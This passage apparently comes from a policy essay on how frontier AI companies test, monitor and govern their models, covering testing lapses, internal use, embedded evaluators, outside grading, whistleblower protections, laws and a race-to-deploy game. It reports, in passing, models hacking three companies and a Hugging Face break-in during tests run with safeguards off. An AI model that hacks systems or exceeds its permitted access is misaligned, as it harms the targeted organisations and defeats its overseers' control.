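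Smaller lapses are probably more common. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run other tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also changed the rule to require tests every six months instead of every three. The change was defensible, because rushing makes tests worse. Few companies have published a list of their own lapses.

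### Use inside the company

Frameworks concentrate on release, but employees use a model long before customers do. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that an unreleased model can do harm because an insider may misuse it or an outsider may steal it. METR wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast them before training starts.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI briefed journalists in Washington in late September 2026. Chan warned that models inside AI companies often haven't been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). He thought this might have contributed to recent incidents but did not name any. The companies' own statements support him. OpenAI had intentionally left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging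 Face break-in, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual monitoring and classifiers when they hacked three companies during tests.

Companies have a reason to switch safeguards off for testing, since a model's refusals to hack would hide how skilled it is at hacking. OpenAI's framework requires testers to use a version that hardly ever refuses. That version is dangerous, so protection depends on isolating it and monitoring what it does. The essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* had criticized companies for apparently doing little such monitoring, even where models wrote security-critical code. OpenAI's August post partly supports this criticism. Before the break-in, the company had not monitored every training run in which a model could use tools.

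OpenAI has since described a stricter practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, which divides a model's life into three stages. The company keeps the model in a sealed environment during research, tests and closely monitors its behaviour during internal use, and adds protection against misuse at scale on release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training happens offline and that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI had gone further in September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

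These measures mostly address models that act on their own, not disloyal employees. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misuse at the High level only for external release, so inside the company it relies on security controls. Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. An employee who wanted to hack a bank would have a better tool than any customer, but would also be easier to identify than one anonymous user among millions, which offers some protection.

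Holding a model back from the public can make the internal problem worse. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise, its staff work with ever stronger models that fewer outsiders have examined. The warning applies less to Mythos Preview than to a model kept wholly secret, because dozens of outside organisations were using Mythos Preview while it was restricted.

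#### A minimum period for tests

One remedy for rushed testing is to set a minimum testing period. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most serious risks and test methods. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compares this with how long outside testers have had access to models. GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented window among recent models at the time. METR got access on 10 July 2025, four weeks (almost exactly 20 business days) before the release.

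A fixed period prevents a company from giving testers only a weekend, but it leaves open when the period starts. If the 20 days begin when the model is ready for sale, employees may already have used it for months. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) shows that practice varied: one company said it had completed outside safety tests only after broad internal use had begun, while another had finished some of them beforehand, including the tests of cyberattack skills. Some problems appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that no existing test had caught. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures and then restored limited use.

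### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can publish findings that executives might prefer to leave out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes regular audits in which independent experts see confidential material and check a company's claims about safety and security, including claims about misuse. It describes four levels of assurance. At the first, which was the best practice at the time, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires much more access to internal information. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet has the technical means to reach the third or fourth level.

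By the end of the year, two companies had let evaluators in.

| | Anthropic, from October 2026 | OpenAI, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six staff members of METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | On site, within an agreed scope |
| What the company may remove | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |

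Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, conversations with employees and settling disputes.

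Comparing outside evaluators to bank examiners overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave. Redaction is the other weakness, as METR found when it studied the pace of Anthropic's research. It was less of a problem in an earlier exercise, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

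Money could also compromise an evaluator. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before switching between auditing and working for an AI company.

Much of this scrutiny concerns models that act against their developers' wishes. METR's early 2026 exercise covered only that danger, and the four assessors at OpenAI look at alignment and monitoring as well as safeguards. For misuse, government institutes that try to break the safeguards are still the more important outside check.

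### Grading the companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on dozens of indicators in six areas. The experts work from public documents and companies' survey answers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range.

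Such grades reward disclosure, so a company with good safeguards will do badly if its legal department is secretive, and one that writes excellent policies but breaks them may do well until the violations are discovered. The institute's own views may also influence which indicators it chooses. These grades predate Anthropic's revised policy, the Hugging Face break-in and the embedded evaluators, so they are a better guide to how the companies compared in 2025 than to how they behave now. The gap between the top three and the rest is large enough to take seriously, but the difference between a C and a C+ is probably too small to matter.

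### Employees who object

Employees often know about a risk before any evaluator does, but they have a lot to lose by speaking up. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it.

Anthropic's current policy lets staff report a suspected breach anonymously, and to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy. The board is told about these reports every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to impose agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public, and in early 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. At OpenAI, employees can raise concerns under a separate policy and can request a summary of a model's test results and of the advice its leaders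 received. Employees can use the summary to tell whether the leaders overrode that advice.

Internal channels work only if the company is willing to listen. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, therefore bars developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public safety arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, so an engineer from another team who happens to find a problem, as Jones did, would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. In the EU, general whistleblower protections have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

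### What the law requires

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main duties to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
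| When it applies | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Assess and reduce serious risks, and give the regulator a report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
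| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American laws mainly require companies to write down what they will do and then do it. California's law, SB 53, could have made the voluntary frameworks binding, but a company can avoid that by keeping a separate document for the law. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions in what it calls separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU, and says its older framework may use different definitions and go beyond what the law requires. Keeping separate documents lets a company set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them, but it also means that no regulator can enforce the company's most ambitious promises.

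The law covers some harms that the companies' own frameworks leave out. OpenAI's framework addresses harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California law sets a lower threshold for a catastrophe, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU code covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025. California also requires large developers to deal with catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries of those risks.

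Europe's rules have the most force. Companies that sign the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its serious risks acceptable, and the European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission has had that power only since August 2026, so its effect on releases is still unclear. The American fines are small by comparison. California's maximum fine for one violation is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 24 minutes in mid-2026.

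### Does restraint only hand the lead to others?

Companies' main argument against stronger promises, which Anthropic made in February, is that a developer who holds back loses customers, money and researchers to a rival that may care less about safety, and the dangerous model appears anyway. The argument has some force, since several companies build models of similar ability, and an attacker refused by one can try another.

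Whether a company acts on the risks it finds depends on how close its rivals are and how long the delay would last. OpenAI's pauses in August did not stop it from releasing Astra in September. A company with a lead like Mythos Preview's can spend a month on safeguards and still be ahead, but it could lose that lead by halting for a year. A company only weeks ahead could lose its lead through any delay. Many safeguards don't require a halt. Classifiers made Claude Opus 4 more expensive to run, but Anthropic still sold it.

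Every company can also make the same argument about the others, and if all of them act on it they will all rush, including those that would rather not. A simple game shows when that happens. Suppose a company values its four possible situations as follows, with illustrative numbers:

| | The rival is careful | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| The company rushes | 3 | 2 |

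This company prefers to be careful as long as the rival is careful too. If *p* is the chance of that, being careful is worth 4*p* on average, and rushing is worth

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Being careful is the better choice for a company when *p*, the chance that its rival will be careful, is above two thirds. A company that thinks this chance is even will therefore rush, although both would do better if both were careful. Trustworthy information about the rival is enough to change behaviour here. Audits and embedded evaluators can raise *p*, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on that kind of evidence.

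Now suppose that rushing past a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes most of the market. Rushing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever the rival does, so better information no longer helps. But if a regulator takes 2 from any company that rushes, rushing is worth only 3*p*, and being careful is better whenever there is any chance that the rival will be careful too. The penalty has to be large compared with the prize, and a fine of $1 million is too small.

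Nobody knows which set of numbers is more accurate, and companies have an interest in saying that they prefer to be careful and hurry only because of others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for the leading developers to pace themselves collectively, with governments changing the incentives and helping to check compliance. A company gives up little by supporting such rules while they don't exist. Its actions reveal more about its preferences when it could act alone with little sacrifice, for instance by blocking an obvious misuse that rivals already block. xAI released Grok's image editor without blocking such a misuse.
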